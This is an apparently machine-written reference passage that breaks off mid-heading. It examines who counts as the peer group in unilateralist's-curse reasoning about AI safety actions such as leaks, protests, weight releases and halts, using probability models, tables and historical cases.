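# Who counts as the peer group in unilateralist's-curse reasoning about AI safety actions

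## The unilateralist's curse and the three groups it refers to

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for a harmful act to happen too often when any one of several well-meaning agents can take it on their own judgement. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the standard account. People who worry about advanced AI now use the idea to argue for restraint. They say that anyone considering leaking a document or launching a protest should first think of all the others who could have done the same and did not. The force of this argument and the resulting advice depend on who those others are. They could be a few dozen specialists or several billion people.

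### How the curse works

Suppose that any one of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by releasing sulfate aerosols, fine particles that reflect sunlight, into the atmosphere. Each nation considers this separately, and nineteen decide against it. The twentieth estimates that the benefits exceed the costs and releases the aerosols, and the average global temperature falls by almost one degree.

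In this example, which Bostrom and colleagues invented, each nation wants what is best for everyone and makes an honest estimate that may be too high or too low. But a single nation can go ahead with the release even if the other nineteen refuse. The outcome therefore depends on the most optimistic of the twenty estimates, which is likely to be well above the true value.

The problem remains even when each agent has good judgement. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay on campaigning for the interests of AI systems, gives the example of ten organisations that each judge a tricky case correctly nine times in ten. The chance that all ten get it right is about 35 per cent, so a bad idea that any one of them could carry out alone will go ahead more often than not.

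Economists call the same pattern in auctions the winner's curse, because the winning bidder tends to pay more than the item is worth. *Economics anomalies are interesting to read about, but do they matter?* (Thaler and Imas, 2025) describes a classroom version in which a teacher auctions the contents of a jar of coins. The average bid falls well below the value of the coins, but the winner almost always overpays. Engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield noticed the effect in bidding for drilling rights. The sites the company won usually held less oil than they had hoped, because it won where its geologists had been unusually optimistic. Similarly, the group in the aerosol case can be too cautious on average and still have a member who acts rashly.

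The two curses differ in what the agents want. A bidder wants a bargain for herself, while a unilateralist wants to benefit everyone, and everyone is harmed by the mistake. They also differ in whether the participants can be counted, which matters more for choosing the peer group. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Nobel Laureate Richard Thaler's New Take on the Classic Winner's Curse*, Imas points out that an extremely over-optimistic winner becomes more likely as more people enter the auction. An auctioneer can at least count the entrants, but nobody keeps such a list for acts like releasing aerosols or starting a campaign. Even in auctions, it can be unclear who belongs to the group. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, allows that the participants may include everyone in the world with any interest in the item, most of whom never bid.

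### What the argument assumes

The basic argument depends on several assumptions. All the agents care about the common good and disagree only about whether the act would serve it. Their errors are independent, so one agent's overestimate doesn't make another's more likely. Any one agent can carry out the act alone, and the act has the same value whoever performs it. Each agent acts on its own estimate without allowing for the others.

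Real cases fit these assumptions loosely. In an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) concede that actual agents will probably start from different beliefs, hold overlapping information and be unsure how many of them there are. Overlapping information can change the result a good deal. If the ten organisations above all took their view from a single report, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance of a wrongful act would fall from about two in three to one in ten.

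As the group widens, it becomes harder to assume that its members share goals. Two safety researchers who disagree about a protest probably want the same thing, but a government and a company it regulates may not. If they don't, part of their disagreement is a conflict of interest, and correcting for errors in judgment won't resolve that part.

The assumption that agents simply act on their own estimates has also drawn criticism. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* describes an agent who notices that her choice matters only if nobody else acts, and who infers from the others' restraint that the act is probably a bad idea. She therefore holds back without needing a special rule. Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*, tested how people behave in eight experiments where participants shared a goal but held different information. Some were economic games with laypeople,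 and others put scenarios to elected policymakers, doctors, lawyers, judges and AI researchers. Participants typically acted too readily, as the curse predicts. They did so less when only a few people could act and knew that the stakes were high, because they were reluctant to be solely responsible for a bad outcome. Assuming that people act on their own estimates is thus a fair first approximation, but a less accurate one for small groups facing grave decisions.

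### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues define a unilateralist situation as one in which any member of a group can bring about or block an outcome, whatever the others do. The definition includes blocking because the same error can run in reverse, which is called the spoiler case. For example, if a treaty takes effect only when every signatory ratifies it, the most pessimistic signatory decides the outcome, and good treaties fail too often.

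They propose a principle of conformity for both kinds of situation. Under this principle, agents acting for the common good should be less willing to act alone, by enough that the curse would disappear if they all did the same. Agents may still act alone, and they can meet the principle in three ways.

- They can pool their data and reasoning before anyone acts, in the hope that the disagreement dissolves.
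- An agent can adjust her own estimate by asking what the act would be worth in the decisive case, where no one else acts and her choice alone fixes the outcome.
- Agents can keep their opinions and defer in what they do, for instance to existing law or to a majority vote, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought".

The three remedies for the unilateralist's curse can refer to different groups of people. An agent who wants to pool information has to know whom to contact. One who imagines the case in which their choice is decisive needs a rough idea of how many others could have acted and what their restraint means. One who defers to a majority needs to know whose majority it is. Yet short statements of the remedy tend to speak of one group. EA Forum's *Unilateralist's curse*, a topic page on the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, suggests, among other remedies,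 that each agent go along with what the rest of "the group" think or do. The page's short definition identifies agents by their power to act, which does not establish whose beliefs deserve deference.

### Able agents, informative abstainers and the electorate

The able agents are those who could carry out the act alone, and their number determines how many chances there are for someone to make the mistake. Armstrong illustrates this by varying the aerosol case, suggesting that most cities, not just nations, could afford such a project. Adding cities makes it almost certain that someone will start, even if most of the world thinks the scheme is terrible and nobody's opinion of it changes.

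The number of agents able to act reveals little about what they think of the act. Informative abstainers are able agents who considered the act, were free to take it and declined because they judged it harmful. If one city studied aerosols and rejected them as harmful, its inaction is evidence about the act, but the inaction of a city whose council has never heard of the technique is not. The essay on digital minds therefore tells a would-be actor to ask how likely it is that others have already had the idea and, if they have, why no one has visibly acted on it.

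The electorate is the group whose majority vote, real or imagined, a would-be actor treats as deciding whether the act should go ahead. Choosing this group is a question of authority as well as evidence. Bostrom and colleagues propose a vote among the able agents, who are often easy to identify. They then mention reasons to include the people whom the act would affect and to exclude an able agent who would ignore the result, but they don't settle the question.

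In the aerosol example, the three groups are hard to tell apart because the same nations fill every role. All twenty were able to act, the nineteen that held back had each considered acting and rejected it, and the twenty would also be the obvious voters. The groups differ more clearly in a historical case from the same paper. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, had a dozen or two European rabbits brought from England to Australia, where their descendants destroyed large swathes of farmland. Many people could have imported rabbits before Austin did, but it is much harder to say how many had considered it and refused because they foresaw the damage. If very few had, Austin could have learned almost nothing from the lack of wild rabbits around him, however many people were able to import them. And a vote among people with the means to ship animals from England might have excluded many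 of the farmers whose land was at stake.

People's ability to carry out an act can also depend on their opinion of it. Bostrom and colleagues describe people who once judged an act to be a bad idea and so never developed the means to carry it out. Any list of able agents omits these people, so they are not counted among the informative abstainers either. Counting able agents at the moment of decision will therefore over-represent those who liked the idea enough to prepare for it.

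The 2016 paper touches on the wider problem when it discusses whistleblowing. It says that whether the principle of conformity gives a harmful recommendation may depend on how one defines the group of "voters or epistemic peers". An epistemic peer is someone whose judgement on a question deserves about as much weight as one's own. Voters and epistemic peers have different roles, since a person may deserve a vote on a matter because it affects her and still know very little about it. "Peer group" is a convenient term for whoever an act counts as unilateral against, but an appeal to the peer group is hard to assess until the speaker says whether the point concerns ability, evidence or authority.

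### Four circles in arguments about AI

People arguing about AI safety usually begin with a group they already have in mind rather than with those three roles. Four such groups are AI safety insiders (the researchers and advocates who work on the dangers of advanced AI), all AI researchers, the public, and governments.

One online exchange brings in several different groups. In *Alistair's shortform*, a thread on the EA Forum, Alistair asked why people who feared AI were not using civil disobedience to force a pause in its development. A respondent warned of a possible unilateralist's curse. Alistair took this to mean that one well-meaning government might pause alone and leave AI development to worse ones. The respondent meant that many users of LessWrong, a web forum where people discuss AI risk, might consider blockading OpenAI's offices, most might conclude that it would backfire, and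 a small minority might do it anyway. Alistair then asked whether the respondent sided with the majority of people at OpenAI. When they discussed protests against fossil fuel companies, the respondent thought these were less prone to the curse, partly because elites and experts widely agree that more carbon dioxide is bad.

Governments, forum users, a company's staff and expert opinion were each treated as the relevant group at some point. Only the switch from governments to forum users drew an explicit correction. The groups' roles also changed, since governments and forum users were described as agents who might act, and experts as people whose agreement could support someone else's action.

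*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* describes unilateral action as action without the consent of "society at large". By that standard, a step that every safety insider supports could still be unilateral. The essay also observes that people bring up the curse especially when they want to stop someone else from acting, which is a reason to check which peer group they have chosen and whether that choice suits their case.

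Governments can also hold the deciding role. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) reports a proposal by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that governments should have the power to block or reverse the release of an AI system if independent assessors find its risks unacceptable. Government decisions would then bind the companies, whereas in Alistair's first reading governments were agents able to act, each free to pause alone.

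The line between insiders and the public also matters in a current dispute about strategy. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, AI safety was for years discussed largely among researchers, executives and the policymakers they could reach. The commentator Anton Leicht opposes building a popular movement, and fears that a badly run one would squander the field's credibility as a source of expertise. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that Congress will address AI regardless, and that whichever organised constituencies take part will shape the law.

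In a hypothetical case, twenty safety researchers have discussed whether somebody should start a public campaign to halt AI development. Seventeen of them oppose it because they expect it to polarise the issue and make AI companies' staff hostile to safety work. An engineer outside their circle, who believes a campaign would do good, starts one.

Relative to the twenty researchers, the engineer is a defector who has overridden a majority of seventeen to three, but among the public the engineer is perhaps one voice among many. The able agents certainly number more than twenty, since such a campaign needs no laboratory or secret knowledge. The seventeen may be informative abstainers, but that depends on whether they ever thought of launching a campaign themselves, whether their employers would have let them, and whether they reached their view separately or took it from the same few people.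 The story leaves out these facts, as well as whether the engineer had any reason to treat the twenty as an electorate, or even knew that they had discussed the matter.

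## How the assumed number of agents changes the risk and the caution required

The engineer who starts a campaign against AI development might count twenty other people who could have done the same, or twenty thousand. The count affects both the chance that someone starts a harmful campaign and how sure each person should be before acting. Simple models quantify both effects and the damage that a wrong count can do.

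### The chance that somebody acts

In the model that Bostrom and colleagues use, an act has a true value V, which is negative if the act is harmful. Each able agent's estimate equals V plus a random error, and she acts if her estimate is above zero. Let p be the chance that one agent mistakes a harmful act for a good one. She avoids the mistake with probability 1 − p. If the errors are independent, all N agents avoid it with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

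P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

The value of p depends on how large the errors tend to be. Bostrom and colleagues assume a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, which makes the typical error the unit of measurement. If V is −1, an agent goes wrong only when her error is greater than +1, and that happens 15.9 per cent of the time. Applying the formula to three levels of harm gives these risks:

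| Able agents | V = −1 | V = −2 | V = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 50% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% | 1% |
| 100 | over 99% | 90% | 13% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | over 99% | 74% |

For a mildly harmful act, the choice between a small peer group and a large one hardly matters. At V = −1, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one of twenty agents will go ahead, and another thousand agents can add only three points. The choice matters much more for a very harmful act. At V = −3, the risk is about 3 per cent with twenty agents and 74 per cent with a thousand. The claim that "a group this size would never do anything so stupid" may therefore be right for twenty agents but badly wrong for a thousand.

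The figures for V = −3 also depend heavily on the bell curve, which makes wild misjudgements very rare. If one person in a hundred would misjudge such an act, instead of about one in 740, the risk with ten agents would be nearly 10 per cent. Nobody has measured how often people misjudge the effects of leaks or protests this badly, so the right-hand column is better read as an illustration of how risk grows than as a forecast. The risk would grow more slowly if the agents' judgements were correlated.

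Larger groups have an advantage when the act is good. At V = +1, a lone agent wrongly holds back 16 per cent of the time, two agents both hold back less than 3 per cent of the time, and four agents almost never all hold back. In the spoiler case, a larger group is instead more likely to block a good act and less likely to let a bad one through.

### How much more cautious to be

Agents can offset the curse by requiring a higher estimate of an action's value before they act. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold for a case in which the actions' true values follow a bell curve around zero, so good and bad actions are equally common. The standard deviation is 1 for both the true values and the agents' errors. A lone agent should then act on any estimate above zero, but the best threshold rises to 0.54 with two agents and 1 with four.

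If four agents use a threshold of 1, the chance that they carry out an act worth −1 falls from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent. But they also miss an act worth +1 about 6 per cent of the time, compared with almost never before.

As Bostrom and colleagues remark, this method typically requires an agent to know or estimate how many others there are, but not to know their names. Agents can therefore use it when they can't pool information, but the result depends on how accurate their count is.

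The thresholds are also derived on the assumption that everybody uses them. If only one of the four agents adopts the threshold of 1 and the others still act on any positive estimate, the risk at V = −1 falls only to 42 per cent. The standard threshold is also not the best one for an agent whose peers are incautious. Suppose that there are two agents and the second acts on any estimate above zero. If the second agent holds back, their estimate must have been negative, which is stronger evidence against acting than an estimate below the standard threshold of 0.54. Solving the model for this case gives the first agent a best threshold of about 0.84. Anyone applying these results therefore needs to consider how the other agents decide as well as how many there are.

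### Reasoning from the decisive case

The thresholds come from asking what the act would be worth in the decisive case, where no one else acts. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* applies this reasoning to a simpler model, in which each agent has only a good or a bad impression of the act. The model is adapted from the jury voting model in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's *Convicting the Innocent* (1998). Where a jury must be unanimous to convict, a vote to convict matters only if every other juror also votes to convict, and a sensible juror takes that into account. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that the unanimity rule can lead to many wrongful convictions and many wrongful acquittals, and that the chance of convicting an innocent person may rise with jury size.

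In the unilateral version, scientists have accidentally created a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery could help others develop defences or build a weapon. Each scientist initially thinks publication is equally likely to be good or bad. Each then independently forms an impression that is correct with probability a, and nobody knows anyone else's impression. If at least one scientist publishes, the world learns of the discovery.

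Suppose that everyone follows the obvious rule and writes the paper if her impression is favourable. A scientist with a favourable impression can reason as follows. If somebody else writes the paper, her own choice changes nothing, so she should think only about the case in which nobody else does. Under the obvious rule, that case arises only if all N − 1 colleagues formed unfavourable impressions. Her favourable impression cancels one of theirs, which leaves N − 2 unfavourable ones. The chance that publication is good is then

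1 / (1 + (a / (1 − a))^(N − 2)).

If impressions are 75 per cent accurate, this chance is 25 per cent in a group of three and about one in 1.6 million in a group of fifteen. She would do better to stay silent, so the obvious rule is not an equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour in which nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour).

Permanent silence isn't an equilibrium either. If the others would stay silent whatever they thought, their silence contains no information, and the scientist has only her own impression to go on. It is right three times in four, so she should write the paper. But the others can reason the same way, which brings back the first problem.

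The post resolves this by letting each scientist act on a favourable impression only some of the time. Call that probability x, and let q be the chance of a good outcome that a scientist requires before acting. If a harmful publication and a missed good one are equally costly, q is 50 per cent. In equilibrium, x makes a scientist with a favourable impression exactly indifferent between writing and staying silent:

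(a / (1 − a)) × ((1 − ax) / (1 − (1 − a)x))^(N − 1) = q / (1 − q).

The first factor is the weight of her own impression, and the second is the weight of the others' silence. Their silence counts against publication because a colleague is more likely to stay silent when publication is bad. Raising x or adding colleagues makes that silence stronger evidence against publication, so x must fall as N grows to keep the two sides equal.

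If impressions are 75 per cent accurate and q is 50 per cent, a scientist with a favourable impression should act about 70 per cent of the time in a group of three, 15 per cent in a group of fifteen and 1.5 per cent in a group of 150. Few people would decide at random whether to publish a pathogen, so a more natural way to apply the result is to act only when one's reasons are unusually strong, even compared with those of other people who favour the act.

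This rule keeps the risk from approaching certainty as the group grows, but errors remain common. Fifteen rational scientists who follow it without being able to talk to each other would publish a harmful discovery about 43 per cent of the time and fail to publish a good one about 18 per cent of the time. If both kinds of discovery are equally common, the group would be wrong in about 30 per cent of cases, whereas a single scientist deciding alone would be wrong in 25 per cent. A majority vote among the fifteen would be wrong less than 2 per cent of the time.

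The remaining risk depends on a and q. In a very large group with impressions that are 90 per cent accurate, the chance of a harmful publication settles at about 24 per cent. With 75 per cent accuracy, raising q to 70 per cent lowers that chance to about 12 per cent, but more than two-thirds of good discoveries then stay unpublished.

### What a wrong count costs

An agent in this model can reason perfectly and still err by using the wrong N. The post doesn't examine this, so the figures below were calculated for this reference using the post's formulas. They again assume impressions that are 75 per cent accurate and a q of 50 per cent. An N of fifteen could represent a company's safety team, and 150 its wider research staff.

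| Actual number | Number each agent believes in | Chance of acting on a favourable impression | Harmful act happens | Good act happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 15% | 43% | 82% |
| 150 | 150 | 1.5% | 42% | 81% |
| 150 | 15 | 15% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 15 | 150 | 1.5% | 5% | 15% |

The size of the group makes almost no difference to the outcome if the agents count it correctly. But if 150 agents each assume a group of fifteen, a harmful act is nearly certain, because each believes she is being cautious enough when her caution would suit only the smaller group.

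Overcounting makes agents too cautious. Fifteen agents who believe they are 150 let a good act happen 15 per cent of the time instead of 82 per cent. This error is easy to overlook because it produces no incident to investigate. If good and harmful acts are equally common, and blocking a good act is as bad as allowing a harmful one, the two miscounts do similar harm overall. The group that undercounts is wrong half the time, and the group that overcounts is wrong 45 per cent of the time. Acting on every proposal, or on none, would also be wrong half the time, so either miscount wastes most of the agents' information.

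These results matter for arguments about AI safety, where people commonly choose N to suit the conclusion they want. Someone who wants to stop a disclosure can count everyone in the world who might conceivably have made it, which makes almost any willingness to act look reckless, while someone who wants to go ahead can count only the three colleagues in the same meeting. A tenfold increase in N can change the advice from "act on a strong case" to "almost never act".

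In some cases the assumed number of agents has no effect on what an agent should do. If a favourable impression makes her 75 per cent confident that the act is good, but she requires 90 per cent because the harm would be so grave, she should hold back even if nobody else could act. At the other extreme, the post describes three agents whose impressions are 60 per cent accurate and who would each accept a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome. By the formula above, the act has a 40 per cent chance of being good in the decisive case, so each should act on any favourable impression. A dispute about the peer group's size matters most between these extremes, where an agent would act if she were alone but might not if others could act too.

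### When nobody knows the number

In auction theory, a bidder should work out what the item would be worth if she won, which depends on the number of rivals, and bid no more than that. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) follows a laboratory design in which each bidder sees a noisy signal of an item's value and the experimenters fix the number of bidders. Studies with people found that winners lose more as that number rises. The same happened with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The average winner lost 2.54 with four bidders and 5.55 with seven.

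The same principle applies when the bidder doesn't know how many rivals she has. She estimates what winning would mean for each possible number and gives more weight to the numbers that are more likely given that she won. The principle doesn't determine where her beliefs about the number should come from.

Game theorists represent such beliefs more explicitly. The economist Roger Myerson introduced games with population uncertainty, in which players don't know exactly who is taking part. *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games* (2020) says that the players share an awareness of how many others might be present and of what type. In the Poisson version, the number of players follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent, individually unlikely events. The paper shows how such a game can arise when each of many people has a small chance of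 taking part. For example, if each of ten thousand people has a 0.15 per cent chance of both having the means to act and thinking of the idea, the number of able agents will follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of fifteen.

Myerson's framework doesn't deal specifically with unilateral acts, but it can extend the two-signal model. With the same accuracy and q as before, a scientist who expects m colleagues on average should act on a favourable impression with probability of about 2.2 / m. That is 16 per cent for fourteen expected colleagues, compared with 15 per cent when the number is known, and 1.5 per cent for 149 in either case. This kind of uncertainty hardly matters, but it is mild. A Poisson count with an average of 150 seldom falls outside the range 125 to 175, while a person who can't decide whether to count the safety team or the whole company is unsure by a factor of ten.

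A rough calculation shows how many more mistakes that wider uncertainty causes. Suppose there are either fifteen scientists or 150, with equal probability, and none of them knows which. If they all use the rate suited to fifteen, they will be wrong 40 per cent of the time on average, and if they use the rate suited to 150, 38 per cent. The best compromise, a rate of around 2 per cent, hardly improves on that. If they knew the number, they would be wrong about 30 per cent of the time. The case for leaning towards the larger number is therefore weak when the two errors are equally bad, but it grows quickly as the harm becomes more serious than the missed benefit.

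Agents' behaviour can reach an equilibrium even if they disagree about N. *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (2025) proves that an equilibrium exists in an election model where voters decide whether voting is worthwhile, even though each may use a different method to estimate the chance of casting the deciding vote. Those voters have opposing preferences, unlike the altruists in the unilateralist's curse. An equilibrium also isn't necessarily good, since people who disagree about the size of their peer group could settle into a pattern where those who count the fewest others act most often.

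One remedy doesn't require an estimate of N, the number of agents. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a norm under which the tallest agent able to act follows her own judgement and everybody else abstains. In their five-agent example, this does nearly as well as the optimal threshold. But the tallest agent must know that she is the tallest, which may be harder than guessing how many others there are. Bostrom and colleagues don't expect the norm to be widely adopted.

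### Whether people adjust for others

The advice to raise one's threshold as the group grows is of little use if people can't follow it, and evidence from auctions suggests that many don't, even with one rival. Avery and Kagel (1997), whose data *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) re-examines, gave each of two bidders a private number between 1 and 4. The item was worth the sum of the two numbers, and the higher bidder won and paid the lower bid. A bidder with the number x who ignores what winning implies about the other's number will add its average, 2.5, and bid x + 2.5. In equilibrium she should bid 2x, because if she only just wins, the other's number is about the same as hers. Inexperienced bidders followed a line of 1.13x + 2.64, which is statistically indistinguishable from x + 2.5 and clearly different from 2x.

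Lewis and colleagues tested directly whether people act alone too readily, and found that they do. Their eight main experiments had 1,518 participants, and three supplementary ones had 847 more. Participants often imposed an event that, judging by their own information, looked only slightly better than the alternative, even when others might have known more. Lewis and colleagues give the synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, as a real-life example. One team made the virus and published its genome, although other researchers might have held back for fear of misuse.

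In the fifth experiment, the size of the group had little effect on people's choices. Baldava describes the rules in *Unilateralist*, a computer simulation of the experiment. A prize is equally likely to be in Box A or Box B. The group must open B if any member chooses it, and otherwise opens A. Each player receives a private hint and is told the chance that it is correct, from 51 to 100 percent. Before seeing the hint, she sets the minimum chance at which she will act on a hint pointing to B.

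Baldava fitted approximate thresholds to the experimental data. For a prize of one cent, the average threshold is 75.8 in a group of three and rises by only 0.025 points for each additional member, reaching about 77 in a group of fifty. The equilibrium threshold rises from about 75 to about 97 over the same range. Players in the smallest groups were therefore close to the right level of caution, while players in large groups were almost equally cautious when they needed to be far more so. Raising the prize to one dollar added 4.4 points to the average threshold, which made groups of three more cautious than the equilibrium requires but left large groups far short of it. These thresholds are a third party's approximations, so the size of the gap is more reliable than the exact figures.

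If fifty players all used a threshold of 77 and the prize was in Box A, at least one of them would wrongly impose Box B more than nine times in ten. At the equilibrium threshold, this would happen about one time in twenty. The equilibrium performs much better here than among the HIV scientists because hints vary in strength. In a group of fifty, someone will probably receive a nearly conclusive hint if the prize is in Box B, so everyone else can safely wait. A large peer group is therefore less of a problem when some members could have decisive evidence than when everyone has the same vague impression.

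Some people do better than these players. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites a study of mock juries in which individuals followed the strategic logic of unanimity, although the theory predicted the group verdicts less well. It also cites work on federal auctions in which firms allowed for the winner's curse impressively well. But those firms could learn from earlier results, which an employee deciding once in a career whether to leak a document cannot do.

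LessWrong has run a small public test of restraint in which the organisers chose N, the number of people able to act. The test was held on Petrov Day, which commemorates Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm. In 2019 the organisers gave 125 users codes that could each take the site's front page offline for a day, and nobody used one. In 2020 they gave codes to 270 users, and one user took the page down by entering a code after receiving a message from someone impersonating the site's administrators.

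If each holder had independently had a 1 per cent chance of using a code, the page would have had a 72 per cent chance of going down in the first year and a 93 per cent chance in the second. One use among 395 codes suggests a lower rate, about a quarter of one per cent, but even at that rate 270 holders would bring the page down about half the time. The exercise tests reliability more than judgement, because nearly everyone agreed that the page should stay up. It came closest to a real unilateralist situation when people debated whether someone should use a code in return for a charitable donation. One side feared that this would weaken the norm of restraint. The other thought that always refusing to act when people might disagree would bias the group towards doing nothing, and that the holders should find out what the majority thought of the trade. The holders could do this because the organisers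 had told them how many of them there were and they could ask each other on the forum.

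## Who is able to act: individuals, companies and governments

The Petrov Day organisers knew how many people could take down the front page because they had handed out the codes themselves. No comparable list exists of who could publish a dangerous method or found an AI company, so someone considering such an act has to work out for herself who else could do it. Her answer will depend on how she describes the act, whether she counts people, companies or countries, and when she counts.

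### Tests for membership

An agent is able to act if she has the necessary access, means and awareness, and if her act would be enough to bring about the outcome whatever the others do. Access means having whatever the act requires, such as a secret file or a laboratory result. Means include money, equipment, skill and legal power. Awareness is knowing that the act is an option. In the airborne HIV example, billions of people know how to post a document online, but only the scientists who made the virus have the information to disclose. A technician who holds the data without realising what they show is not yet able to disclose the discovery, though a colleague's remark could quickly change that.

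People count as able to act even if they don't have permission. An employee who would lose her job for copying a secret file can still copy it, so she adds to the chance that somebody will.

People often call an act unilateral when one agent could start it but not complete it. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* lists several things a single organisation might try, including starting an AI rights movement and persuading governments to pass laws. An organisation can lobby on its own, but it can't legislate, and lawmakers who disagree can block the law. So no organisation can bring about a bad law alone, though one may be enough to cause a backlash through clumsy lobbying. The would-be actor therefore has to say which outcome she fears before she can count the agents able to cause it alone.

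Whether one act is enough also depends on who could undo it. Armstrong describes a researcher whose software finds a promising malaria drug but flags possible side effects. He thinks she should almost certainly pass the molecule on, because drug development has many later stages for catching such dangers. The designer of leaded petrol in the 1920s could not rely on similar later checks, because governments then were poorly equipped to control pollution.

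Armstrong reasons the same way about the aerosol case. He counts cities among the possible participants, but says it feels very unlikely that a single city would start such a project over the world's objections. Countries usually settle such matters through long negotiations, in which they also share information and estimates. Many cities could afford to release aerosols, but far fewer could keep going against the world's opposition.

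He draws a similar line between large and small technology companies. A company the size of Google can bring a product to so many people at once that governments are unlikely to regulate it away if it proves popular, even if it harms a large group. Regulators have a better chance of reining in a small company's product after its release, so Armstrong thinks small companies have less need to worry about the curse. That advice suits products that a company runs on its own computers, but not the release of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with suitable hardware can use the weights to run the model, and a small developer can't recall the copies any more than a large one can.

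The table applies the tests to four acts that come up in arguments about AI.

| Act | Is one agent enough? | What the act requires | Who is able |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model's weights | Yes, because nobody can recall the copies | The files and somewhere to post them | The developer, and anyone who can copy its files |
| Publishing a risky method | Yes, if readers can follow it | Knowing the method and what it does | Its discoverers, people they tell, and later rediscoverers |
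| Founding an AI lab | Rarely, because others must fund and staff it | Money, computing power and skilled people | Founders who can find willing backers |
| Imposing a halt | Yes within one company or country, but not worldwide | Control of the company or legal power over it | Company heads and governments, each within their own reach |

A worldwide halt is a spoiler case because any capable developer who carries on can defeat it. Such halts can still work for a time if the group is small and willing. Bostrom and colleagues recall that in 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until their conference at Asilomar in February 1975.

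Publishing a method can increase the number of people able to use it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of gene drives, which spread an altered gene through a wild population by passing it to nearly all offspring. At first, few laboratories may be able to release an altered organism or publish instructions for making one, but once one laboratory publishes the instructions, many more can release an organism.

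Agents who are able to act may also differ widely in how likely they are to make a mistake. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* notes that error-prone agents will take harmful actions more often and will probably carry them out worse. Suppose nine careful groups each have a 2 per cent chance of going ahead with a harmful act, and a tenth group has a 40 per cent chance. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 50 per cent. Without the nine careful groups it would still be 40 per cent, so identifying the reckless group matters more than counting the groups correctly.

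### When an act takes two

The same essay describes a case in which many advocates for digital minds share a goal, and it takes only two of them to start an AI rights movement. Most of them see that starting one now would do harm, but two disagree and start it. A small optimistic minority has decided the outcome, even though this isn't a unilateralist situation by the usual definition. The essay places the case on a spectrum from letting anyone act alone to requiring everyone's consent.

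How much protection a second agent provides depends on the size of the group. The figures below assume that each organisation independently has a one-in-ten chance of mistaking a harmful idea for a good one, and that organisations in favour always find each other.

| Organisations | Risk if one is enough | Risk if it takes two | Risk if it takes three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 65% | 26% | 7% |
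| 20 | 88% | 61% | 32% |
| 50 | over 99% | 97% | 89% |

Requiring two organisations to act together works like a majority vote when there are only three organisations. With fifty, there will almost certainly be two willing to act, even though they are a tiny minority. Twenty-two organisations that must act in pairs pose about the same risk as ten that can each act alone.

In practice, two optimists may never meet, which lowers the risk. But an optimist who knows she needs a partner can look for one, and may persuade somebody who would otherwise have judged the idea harmful. Requiring a partner is a much better safeguard if the optimist can't choose who it is. If each of the ten organisations can act only with approval from the same outside reviewer, who also errs one time in ten, the risk is about 7 per cent instead of 26.

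Founding a lab is closer to the case where the optimist can choose. A founder needs an investor, but she can ask one after another until somebody agrees, and those who refuse cannot stop the others from accepting. If ten investors each have an independent one-in-ten chance of wrongly backing a harmful lab, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will.

### Companies and countries as single agents

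If ten companies could release similar models and one does, the release is the act of one company, even if that company debated it internally for months and thinks of it as a collective decision. Likewise, a parliament's vote to allow something that affects the whole world is the act of one country.

Internal debate can still reduce the risk. Suppose ten companies could each release a harmful model, and in each company a panel of nine employees decides by majority vote. Each panellist has a one-in-five chance of wrongly favouring release. If the panellists judge independently, each panel wrongly approves release about 2 per cent of the time, and the chance that at least one company releases its model is 18 per cent. But colleagues often rely on the same internal tests and the same few experts. If the members of each panel always err together, each company is wrong 20 per cent of the time,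 and the chance of at least one release rises to 89 per cent. If all ninety panellists judged independently and took a single majority vote, they would almost never approve the release.

A similar problem arises when people defer to the law instead of their own judgement. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if an act has international effects but no international law covers it, deferring to national laws would create a new unilateralist situation between nations. The nation with the most favourable view of the act is the most likely to allow it. Even if every company obeyed its own government, the most permissive government would still decide the outcome.

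Governments can also limit a company's ability to act alone. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the US National Security Agency scrutinises unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knows. He says that the Trump administration has rejected or pulled back several models. If that is right, an American company with a very capable new model can't be sure it will be able to release it on its own decision, because the government has become a possible spoiler, an actor that can block the release.

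The number of able agents among a company, its forty researchers and its government depends on how each could act, so it isn't necessarily forty-two. If the researchers can release a model only by persuading the company's management, the company counts as one agent. If each researcher could copy the files and post them, there are at least forty agents, even if management has firmly decided against release. Agents should be counted at the level where someone could go ahead without anyone else being able to stop them, which can be lower than management believes.

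Bostrom and colleagues give a historical case in which counting only governments would have badly misled people about who could act. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had decided not to reveal it. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism for themselves and published it, because they believed that secrecy was shielding nuclear policy from public scrutiny.

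### How the group grows

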